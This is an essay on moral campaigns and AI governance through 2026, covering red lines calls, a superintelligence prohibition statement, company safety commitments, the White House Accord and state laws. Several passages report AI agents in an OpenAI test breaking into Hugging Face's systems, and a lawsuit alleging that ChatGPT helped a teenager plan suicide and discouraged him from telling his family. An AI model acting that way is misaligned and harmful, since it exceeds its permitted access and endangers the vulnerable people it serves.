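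The organisers also relied on grafting. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies had promised to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. The organisers presented international red lines as a way to make those thresholds common and enforceable. They cited the treaties on nuclear proliferation and biological weapons as proof that rivals can agree. A reader objected that the biological weapons treaty has no verification system and that the Soviet Union violated it. The organisers accepted the point and said this was why they mentioned verification and enforcement in their text.

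#### What happened to the deadline

The organisers suggest that governments could endorse a first set of red lines at a summit in India in February 2026, then agree on clearer ones at a UN meeting in Geneva in July. By the end of the year, the General Assembly could pass a resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of willing governments could start negotiating a treaty themselves.

By September 2026, about three months before the deadline, governments had not met even the lower of the organisers' two targets for the year, a formal start to talks. In *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), AI Safety Connect, CeSIA and The Future Society were still asking them to open negotiations. In November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to establish safeguards within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). That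 timetable would run almost a year past the campaign's deadline.

The campaign can still point to some progress. Bengio presented the call to the UN Security Council in the week of its launch. A year later, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission asked for mandatory testing of frontier models and raised the possibility of an international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). By 24 September 2026, AI Safety Connect counted more than 27 heads of state and government behind the statement. In November, France persuaded OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others to sign a Paris Call that includes a promise of shutdown mechanisms, one of the campaign's own examples. CeSIA complained that the Paris Call lacked enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

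It is hard to know how much of this the campaigners caused. Governments also had new reasons to act, because AI agents had broken into the systems of the company Hugging Face that summer during an OpenAI test. But the leaders' language about keeping AI under human control was close to what the campaign had been circulating among diplomats for a year.

The AI Safety Connect statement also narrowed the demand, asking governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, until developers can do it safely. It called for a common threshold that an independent body could check, because companies now set and judge their own limits. By 28 September, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed. That is far fewer than signed the 2025 call, but the statement was only four days old and asked for something more specific.

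### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, a month after the red lines call, the Future of Life Institute published a stricter demand. This American campaign group and think tank asked for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". It would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and until there was strong public support for doing so. (The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), now carries the date 27 March 2026.)

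The signatories were unusually varied. They included Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple; and Prince Harry. Beatrice Fihn, who led the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons when it won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017, also signed. She has experience of winning a treaty that the great powers opposed.

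Signatories this varied may not all have agreed to the same thing. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, said the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Stephen Fry, the actor, said there was no need to pursue superintelligence at all. A government that licensed superintelligence after strict tests might satisfy Russell but not Fry. The two conditions for lifting the prohibition allow both readings, because nobody has defined how broad a consensus or how strong a public mandate would be enough.

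#### The poll

The institute released a national American poll along with the statement:

| Position | Share of Americans (%) |
|---|---|
| Support robust regulation of AI | 73 |
| Think nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable | 64 |
| Support the status quo of unregulated development | 5 |

Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the institute, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He appears to have subtracted the 5 per cent from 100, which counts everyone who was unsure as an opponent. The 64 per cent, still a large majority, is a better measure of support for the campaign's demand.

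People who worry about AI may not vote on the issue. Polls in September 2026 found that voters were worried about AI but ranked economic issues higher (Scanlon, 2026, *Voters concerned about AI advancement, data center construction, polls show*). Politicians can safely ignore a majority that cares more about something else. By contrast, the Dissenters who helped to end British slavery decided elections even though they were a minority.

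By September 2026 the institute was asking for more immediate measures. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), its president called on every country to license AI companies before they develop or release a system. He also wanted countries to halt recursive self-improvement, bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from their markets, and hold executives criminally liable if their systems cause significant harm. These measures are easier to turn into law than a ban on superintelligence because a regulator could carry out each one. They also bring the institute's position close to that of the groups behind the red lines call, whose September statement it signed.

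### Lobbyists and protesters

Signing a statement requires little of the signatory, so some groups put pressure on politicians and companies more directly. ControlAI, based in London, briefs legislators one at a time and asks them to support binding rules in public, the same kind of patient work that Canadian landmine campaigners did in the early 1990s. By December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had publicly supported such rules, but Britain has not passed the law ControlAI wants.

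In February 2026, the Future of Life Institute began a multimillion-dollar campaign for state and federal AI rules in the United States. One of its clearest results came in Florida the next month, when Governor Ron DeSantis told state agencies to work with the institute on protecting families from harmful AI companion apps. The agencies were to develop training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm, neither of which would slow the development of a frontier model.

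The Vatican's supporters describe a similar pattern in Washington. *Pope Leo XIV’s Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill* (Flores, 2026) reports that Catholic policy experts said the encyclical was shaping conversations in Congress and could help bring about rules on children's online safety and protections for workers. The experts spoke as advocates, and Congress had not yet passed a federal AI law. If they are right, moral campaigns on AI will win first where there are already identifiable victims, as Keck and Sikkink's argument about bodily harm would predict.

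PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, organises demonstrations for an international halt to the training of the most powerful models. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi did the same outside Google DeepMind's in London. Trazzi asked the head of DeepMind to state publicly that it would stop developing frontier models if the other major companies agreed to stop too. He was asking DeepMind to reveal its threshold, in Granovetter's sense, and the company would not have had to stop unless the others made the same promise. Both men ended their strikes without winning the concessions they sought.

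Much of the power of the suffragettes' hunger strikes came from the government imprisoning and force-feeding the women. AI companies mostly ignored the people who went on hunger strike over AI. These strikers were free to stop and go home, so newspapers had no cruelty to report.

### How much an encyclical changes minds

The best evidence on papal influence comes from *Laudato si'*, Pope Francis's June 2015 encyclical on the environment. Like *Magnifica Humanitas*, it dealt with a technical subject that scientists had been warning about for years, and it received a great deal of press coverage.

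Li, Hilgard and colleagues studied the encyclical's effect in *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?* (2016). They surveyed 1,381 Americans by telephone shortly before its release and another 1,374 afterwards, including more than 700 Catholics in total. Overall, they found no direct effect on how serious people thought climate change was. Only about 22 per cent had heard of the encyclical.

Liberals who had heard of the encyclical were more concerned about climate change than liberals who hadn't, while conservatives who had heard of it were less concerned than conservatives who hadn't. Conservative Catholics who knew about it also saw the pope as less credible on climate change. The study can't prove that the encyclical caused this split, since people who follow the news tend to have firmer opinions anyway. But it doesn't support the hope that conservative Catholics would set aside their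 politics because the pope had spoken.

Two other studies are more encouraging for campaigners. *The Francis Effect* (2015), by Maibach, Leiserowitz and colleagues, compared surveys from the spring and autumn of that year and found that concern about global warming had risen, especially among Catholics. When asked directly, 17 per cent of Americans and 35 per cent of Catholics said the pope had influenced their views. But people are poor judges of what influenced them, and Francis had also toured the United States that September. *Brief exposure to Pope Francis heightens moral beliefs about climate change* (2017), by Schuldt, Pearson and colleagues, avoided this problem with an experiment on about 1,200 Americans. Those who saw a photograph of Francis before answering questions were somewhat more likely to regard climate change as a moral issue.

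These results are compatible. A pope seems able to make people think of a technical problem as a moral one, which is the framing norm entrepreneurs need. Getting people to change sides is harder, especially when they already associate each side with a political party.

#### Polling since Magnifica Humanitas

The polling published so far measures how Americans feel about Leo, not whether he changed their views on AI. Pew surveyed 9,750 adults between 26 May and 1 June 2026, in the week after the encyclical appeared. Catholic Culture's *Most US Catholics view Pope favorably* reports that 78 per cent of Catholics viewed him favourably, down from 84 per cent a year earlier. *Pope Leo is very popular* (Hertzler-McCain, 2026) reports favourable views among 84 per cent of Catholics who lean Democratic and 72 per cent of those who lean Republican.

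A 12-point gap is modest by American standards, and Leo remains popular with both groups. He also has an advantage over Francis, because concern about AI does not yet follow party lines as closely as concern about climate change did in 2015. His quarrels with Trump could change that. The two have argued over immigration and the war in Iran, and they now disagree about AI too. Pew Research Center's *Most US Catholics view Pope Leo favorably* (2026) found that 51 per cent of Catholics thought Trump had been too critical of Leo, while only 19 per cent thought Leo had been too critical of the Trump administration. Most Catholics therefore do not side with Trump against the pope, but if AI safety comes to look like another dispute between the two men, some Republicans will have a new reason to reject it.

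Even Catholics who agree with Leo may not vote accordingly. *Magnifica Humanitas is not so bad for digital minds*, an essay on whether AI systems should have legal rights, argues that American Catholics seldom follow the pope when they vote. It also argues that evangelicals, who vote more as a bloc, have more influence over laws on AI rights. If the same is true of other AI laws, Moore's and Kim's signatures may matter more in Congress than their small share of the press coverage suggests.

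The encyclical may influence elites more than voters. McLellan (2026) reports in *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical* that both men had endorsed it three months after its release. The landmine ban also owed more to a few dozen ministers and generals than to changes in public opinion, though endorsing the encyclical is not the same as voting for a bill.

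### Objections to the campaigners' standing

Critics have asked why anyone should defer to the pope, whom nobody elected to regulate software, or to Nobel laureates in chemistry, whose prize does not qualify them in arms control. One reader of the red lines announcement objected that prestige does not mean someone understands the subject. Campaigners can reply that they are asking elected governments to decide, and that nobody elected the heads of AI companies either. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute says the developers never asked humanity whether this was OK. This answers the charge that campaigners are usurping power, but it does not show that their proposals are good, which depends on the arguments rather than on who signed.

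The Catholic Church has an additional problem, because it is asking companies to accept independent oversight after failing for decades to police sexual abuse by its own clergy. Hurley (2026), in *The Catholic Church has had its own governance failures*, says it is fair to raise this but argues that Pope Leo understands those failures, since he thanks journalists in the encyclical for helping the Church to reform. Having seen what happens without outside scrutiny, the Church may have something useful to teach others, but victims who are still waiting for justice might reasonably want it to apply the lesson to itself first.

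Another objection is that the campaigners speak for one culture. Leo's argument rests on a Christian account of what a person is, and the best-known signatories of both 2025 statements are largely from Western countries. The religious breadth of the Rome Call partly answers this objection, as does the signature of Ya-Qin Zhang, a leading Chinese computer scientist, on the red lines call. But China has no diplomatic relations with the Holy See, which recognises Taiwan instead, and Chinese developers have little reason to heed American evangelicals. This weakness matters more for AI than it did for landmines, because China is one of the few countries that build frontier models.

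The most damaging objection may be that campaigners are too close to the industry. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported fears that the Vatican was dealing with the "digital devil" it was warning against. Anthropic sells frontier models, and a seat beside the pope is good publicity for a company that presents itself as the responsible one. The usual reply is that the encyclical attacks the power of technology companies in terms no public relations department would have chosen. The Red Cross has also always had to talk to the armies it monitors, but it does not invite generals to help launch its appeals. The Vatican could have defended its independence more easily if it had met Olah in private.

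The campaign's funding raises similar doubts. The Future of Life Institute, which co-sponsored the Vatican's October meeting according to the Associated Press, received $10 million from Elon Musk in 2015. Musk later founded xAI, which competes with the companies the institute criticises. The institute's proposals would restrain xAI just as much as OpenAI, though a suspicious reader could still see a rival's money behind the campaign. In 2021 the institute also received cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network. A donation that large from outside the AI industry makes the institute less dependent on any developer. Still, AI campaigners will find it harder than the landmine campaigners did to seem disinterested while so much of the field's money and expertise comes from people who have built or financed AI.

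### How far each demand has travelled

The demands have made unequal progress, and the ones that would restrict developers most have the fewest governments behind them:

| Demand | Furthest result by early December 2026 | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Companies should follow ethical principles | Companies and many religious leaders signed the Rome Call | Widely endorsed, but too general to be a norm |
| AI must stay under human control | More than 27 heads of state and government signed a statement | Late emergence |
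| Governments should agree on red lines by the end of 2026 | No agreement, though some of the campaign's language has reached diplomacy | Emergence |
| Developers should limit recursive self-improvement | Campaign groups and the UN human rights chief have asked for it | Early emergence |
| Nobody should build superintelligence until it is safe and the public agrees | Prominent signatories and majority support in an American poll, but no national ban | Early emergence |

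The demand for human control is the one most plausibly approaching a tipping point. Twenty-seven leaders represent about 14 per cent of the world's states, which is well short of Finnemore and Sikkink's threshold of one-third but close to Petrova's tipping point of 29 states for landmines.

The commitments are much less alike. Those 29 governments wanted to ban a weapon that many of them owned. The leaders who signed in 2026 called for testing and a possible oversight body, and most of them govern countries with no frontier developer to restrain. Canada invited other governments to negotiate a landmine treaty that unwilling governments could not veto. None of the 2026 signatories has yet done the same for frontier AI.

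## How companies' promises on AI become duties

The limits that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google work under began mostly as voluntary commitments, public promises that no law requires a company to keep. A company under criticism makes a promise, and may then publish a policy on how it will keep that promise and let outsiders check whether it does. Legislators can later turn the policy into a legal duty. Until they do, a company can stop at any point, and several have.

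### The 2023 White House pledges

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of the most powerful models for six months. In May, Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. No laboratory paused, but in July seven companies made eight promises to the White House, including promises to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and report publicly on what the models could do. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

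The warnings probably helped to put AI on the White House's agenda, but ChatGPT's popularity had already made the subject hard to ignore. Campaigners also got much less than the pause they had asked for, which would have delayed the companies' progress by months. The promises mostly described work that some of the companies were already doing.

#### How well companies kept them

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the promises' own wording. A company earned a point for each indicator it had met, according to its own public documents up to the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

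| Company | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83 |
| Anthropic | 80 |
| Google | 77 |
| Microsoft | 73 |
| Amazon, Meta | 67 |
| IBM | 53 |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50 |
| Cohere | 43 |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37 |
| Apple | 13 |

The published average is 53 per cent. (The individual scores produce that average only if Adobe earned 50 rather than 37, so its entry may be a misprint.)

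Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another, but the company scores they report average 17 per cent.

A zero does not prove that a company broke its promise. The company may have good security but not describe it, since details could help a thief. Other scores were generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores therefore measure what companies have shown the public, which may overstate or understate what they have done.

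Companies seem to have kept their promises most reliably where doing so also helped them sell their products. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also advertises them. But only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other companies. Peer pressure could explain part of the gap, because the forum publishes guidance on meeting such commitments, but its members also have the most staff and receive the most public attention. The study also cannot show that any company changed its behaviour because of a promise, since nobody recorded what the companies would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies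 report on their progress six months after making a commitment, which the White House had not required.

A company that breaks a promise can sometimes face legal consequences even without a new statute. Tech Policy Press' *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments are a Game Changer* pointed out that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. If a company promised rigorous testing and did not do it, the FTC could use the company's own records as evidence. But this works only if the promise is specific enough to tell whether the company broke it. The companies also promised to work "to proactively manage the risks of AI", and it is hard to imagine a court finding that one of them had not done so.

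### From a promise to a published policy

In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a more specific promise. By the next summit, in February 2025, they would publish safety frameworks that set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Four more companies joined later. By the end of 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a framework, according to METR, a research group that tests AI models.

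Anthropic and OpenAI had both published safety frameworks in 2023. The Seoul commitments spread this practice to other companies, much as early adopters spread norms in Finnemore and Sikkink's account. Rivalry probably helped, because a company without a framework looked less responsible than its competitors.

SaferAI, a French non-profit, scores the frameworks against risk management principles from industries where accidents kill people. It looks at how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35 per cent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18. A year later the highest score was still Anthropic's 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practices from all the frameworks would have scored 59 per cent. Companies could therefore improve a good deal by copying one another, and competitive pressure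 is the most likely reason they have not. The scores measure what companies have written, so a company could score well and still ignore its own policy.

A published policy at least lets critics quote a company's own commitments. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing the model's safety documentation. That August, *Time* reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter from PauseAI accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promise. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, this is modest evidence of a norm, because Google denied the breach instead of dismissing the standard as unimportant. The letter led to nothing further that would have made Google regret the delay.

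#### Why companies can follow their policies and still fail

A commentary in Fortune (2026) noted that each company sets its own thresholds and decides how much to disclose. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was supposed to oversee, and FAA managers overruled objections from the agency's own engineers.

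Barkett and colleagues also draw on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had seen damage to the rocket seals on earlier flights, but every safe landing made the damage seem more acceptable. In the end, those who wanted to delay the launch had to prove that it was unsafe. If each model an AI company released without a disaster made the next one easier to approve, the company could come to accept greater risks in the same way, without anyone breaking a rule or acting in bad faith.

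Barkett and colleagues chose three well-documented disasters, so their paper can explain how organisations drift but not how often they do. Many companies certify parts of their own work without causing any deaths. Still, the paper gives a good reason not to treat a published policy as sufficient. It recommends outside evaluators who have the power to publish their findings and are not funded by the companies they evaluate.

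### The White House Accord

In 2026 the American government was again relying on agreements with companies. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI were reported to have agreed to let officials test new models before release (Washington Examiner, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, 2026). An executive order followed on 2 June, with a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, but the administration kept the framework confidential. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) described the resentment this caused among smaller developers. In September a group of advocates asked President Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). A secret rule can't easily become socially binding, because outsiders can't criticise a company for breaking one they have never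 seen.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, was public. The administration now calls all AI "super intelligence". The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon signed the 2023 pledges but not the accord.

As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, the accord describes four layers of control:

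1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and ensures that they do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses them as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, according to Political Wire's *Trump Announces Vague ‘Morally Binding’ AI Deal* (2026). The accord creates no legal duty and provides no penalty. Whether it is socially binding will become clear only if a company breaks it.

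The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies accepted some after a meeting with the administration's AI task force in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to hold a board committee meeting.

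These deadlines are an improvement on 2023, because anyone can check in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the accord sets no date for the auditors to finish. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The companies also choose the auditors, who report to the board. An auditor who depends on a company for business and information may come to trust it too much, as the FAA did with Boeing.

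#### Why the companies signed

Moral pressure is a weak explanation for the accord, because Pope Leo made his remarks on the papal plane only the day before the signing. The summer's incidents are a better explanation. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July, and Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar episodes. Mascellino connects these disclosures to the accord's clause on hacking.

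Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored employees' concerns about security months before the Hugging Face break-in. Those employees knew more about the danger than any bishop or Nobel laureate, but their concerns didn't get the company's attention until the break-in happened.

Lawsuits also gave companies a reason to act. OpenAI faces a class action over the break-in, and Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its planned share offering. An outside audit could help a company show that it had taken reasonable care. Duball also notes that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors, he left out the FTC, the agency best placed to punish companies for breaking their promises.

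Some companies may have hoped to avoid stricter rules, as biotechnology firms did when they followed the DNA research guidelines. At the launch, the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). But some signatories say they want to go further. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord "a start", and its text allows for governments eventually turning the measures into law. AI executives had also proposed a common system of standards to the G7 in June. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argued that governments should accept only if they and civil society help write the standards.

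### State laws that enforce companies' own policies

Congress has passed no equivalent law. Trump opposes one, and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said in September that technology had made the House's earlier proposals obsolete. States have acted instead.

California was the first to legislate, succeeding on its second attempt. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down and to hire an outside auditor every year. Hinton and Bengio supported it, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a panel of academics for advice. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which drew on the panel's report and had Anthropic's support.

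California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers. If a company breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

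This law turns the companies' promise into a legal duty. They had already promised in Seoul to write frameworks, and California can now fine them for ignoring those frameworks. The promise also made the law easier to pass, because the largest companies had already done much of what the law required.

Under this design, a company still writes most of its own standard, so it can reduce its legal risk by promising less. The maximum fine is only 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. A company may worry more about the publicity and the possible use of a violation in a private lawsuit. The computing threshold may also become outdated, since developers keep finding ways to train better models with less computing.

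New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same revenue threshold and also requires companies to publish frameworks, but they must report critical incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Illinois has thus adopted the audits that Newsom rejected in 2024. Companies that hire auditors under the White House Accord will have a year of practice before Illinois requires audits. They could use that experience to comply with the law or to argue that it is unnecessary.

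Moral authorities deserve more credit for these laws than for the accord. Scientists and campaign groups argued for them over several years, and experts helped write the version California passed. The Hugging Face break-in can't have prompted SB 53, which Newsom signed ten months earlier, and Illinois legislators had almost certainly finished their bill before the break-in. But when scientists and the largest companies disagreed in 2024, the companies won. The duties that survived were mostly ones that at least one leading developer could accept. Congress could still override them, and some of its members have tried to block state AI laws.

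### The proposed ban on superintelligence

The campaigners' strictest demand has reached Congress, but only as a bill. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

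Unlike the state laws, the bill does not rely on companies' promises. No frontier developer has a policy against building superintelligence, so Congress would have to define what it is banning. Critics have focused on this definition. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. A list of precursor traits that is too broad would ban products that millions of people use, but if the list is too narrow, a developer might reach superintelligence without its systems showing any of those traits.

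The bill has not become law and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless the sponsors reintroduce it. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress. In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders called AI a national emergency and again asked for a ban.

Casar's narrower version resembles what campaign groups had begun to ask for in September, which suggests they are influencing at least the wording of proposals. They have not yet won enough votes to pass one.

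### Anthropic's six-week delay

A company can also restrain itself without a law or a joint promise. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that no incident had prompted the decision. He wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend.

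The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from building more powerful models to other projects, including alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Customers can still use its existing models, and smaller-scale research continues.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks.

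Anthropic's delay may lose it customers and prestige but do little to slow AI development, because its competitors go on training and its own researchers can use the time to prepare a better model. Britain faced a similar problem when it gave up the slave trade and slave traders began sailing under other flags. The delay would matter much more if it persuaded another developer to delay too.

Anthropic's moral and commercial motives are hard to separate. Its co-founder appeared beside the pope in May, and many of its employees share the campaigners' worries. But the company is about to sell shares and its reputation rests on safety, so it has commercial reasons to look careful. Amodei also wants rules for the whole industry. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that he presented the announcement as the second part of a September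 essay calling for a slowdown. A company that has made a sacrifice itself can ask for such rules more credibly.

#### Why companies do not simply agree to slow down

The obvious solution is for all the leading developers to delay together, as the hunger striker outside Google DeepMind's office had asked. But competitors who agree to limit what they produce risk breaking antitrust law, which exists to stop companies from colluding against their customers. AI companies have therefore asked for an exemption.

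According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson is suspicious of companies that ask for more regulation and, at the same time, for permission to agree on limits. His opinion matters more because he is also a vice chair of the task force that set the accord's deadlines. His suspicion is reasonable because an agreement to slow down could also protect leading companies from new competitors and keep prices high.

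Antitrust law may be less of an obstacle than it looks. Miller, a practising lawyer, writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies can already cooperate on safety in several ways without an exemption. But a joint promise to stop training, which is what would solve Anthropic's problem, is probably much harder to defend than sharing test methods.

### The Pentagon's penalty for keeping limits

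The US government has also punished Anthropic for a limit it tried to keep. The company asked for assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger military systems.

Courts have disagreed about whether this was lawful. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood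 in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026). Amodei signed the accord at the White House four days after Anthropic lost the appeal.

Anthropic's limit on weapons was close to what Pope Francis had asked of the G7 in 2024, and to what Leo would ask of governments in October. Papal support for the principle did not protect Anthropic when it tried to apply it. The appeals court's reasoning could also apply to other developers, because any developer that keeps enough control over a model to enforce its own rules has some ability to influence that model.

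The same administration thus praised Anthropic for promising to monitor its models and penalised it for trying to restrict how the military used them. The promises in the accord required nothing of the government, while the limits on Claude would have restricted what the government could do. Any rival considering similar limits must now weigh the possible loss of military contracts, and the Pentagon can give its business to a developer that asks for no assurances.

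## Whether the harm from frontier AI is clear enough

Companies and officials reacted faster to a few break-ins in the summer of 2026 than to years of warnings from scientists, as Keck and Sikkink's condition would predict. That condition is bodily harm to vulnerable or innocent people, with few steps between the act and the injury. Landmines meet it exactly, because a soldier buries the mine and a child steps on it.

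"Clear" can also mean either that an outcome would clearly be terrible or that it will clearly happen, and people may agree on the first but not the second. Few people dispute that human extinction would be bad, so the argument about superintelligence is almost entirely about how likely it is to cause extinction. In the landmine debate, by contrast, governments that opposed the ban accepted that mines maimed civilians but said they needed them anyway.

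### Why one victim can matter more than thousands

Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, tested how people respond to different kinds of victim. An experimenter paid 121 people sitting alone in a university student centre in Pennsylvania five dollars each to complete a survey about technology products, then gave each of them a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. Some letters gave statistics about hunger in Africa, while others showed a photograph of one little girl and described her briefly. People who read the statistics gave $1.17 on average, and people who read about the girl gave $2.83.

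The researchers also gave half of the participants a short lesson before the letter, explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. The lesson reduced donations to the girl to $1.36 but did not significantly increase donations to the statistical victims, who received $1.26. In another experiment, with 159 people, participants gave $2.38 after reading the girl's story alone, $1.14 after reading the statistics alone, and $1.43 after reading both, so adding statistics to the story reduced donations. Even answering a few arithmetic problems beforehand reduced what people gave to the girl.

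This finding is awkward for campaigners against superintelligence because their central claim is a probability. If it also applies to politics, asking a legislator to weigh a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe encourages the kind of thinking that made donors less generous.

But the effect may be much weaker than these donations suggest. *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's database of repeated experiments, lists one attempt to replicate the study, in which Maier and colleagues (2024) found no support for the effect. Pooled analyses of similar experiments do find that identified victims receive more, but only slightly. Past campaigns are better evidence that clear harm matters. The infant formula activists could point to sick babies, and landmine survivors spoke to parliamentary committees.

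### How different AI harms fit the condition

#### Children and chatbots

Injury to children through chatbots fits the condition best. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped him plan his death and discouraged him from letting his family find out. In September his father told a US Senate subcommittee what had happened. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died in 2024 after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, testified at the same hearing.

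The alleged causal chain is short. A company offers a chatbot to the public, a child confides in it, its replies make things worse, and the child dies. The victim is plainly innocent, and the stored conversation gives parents and courts a word-for-word record.

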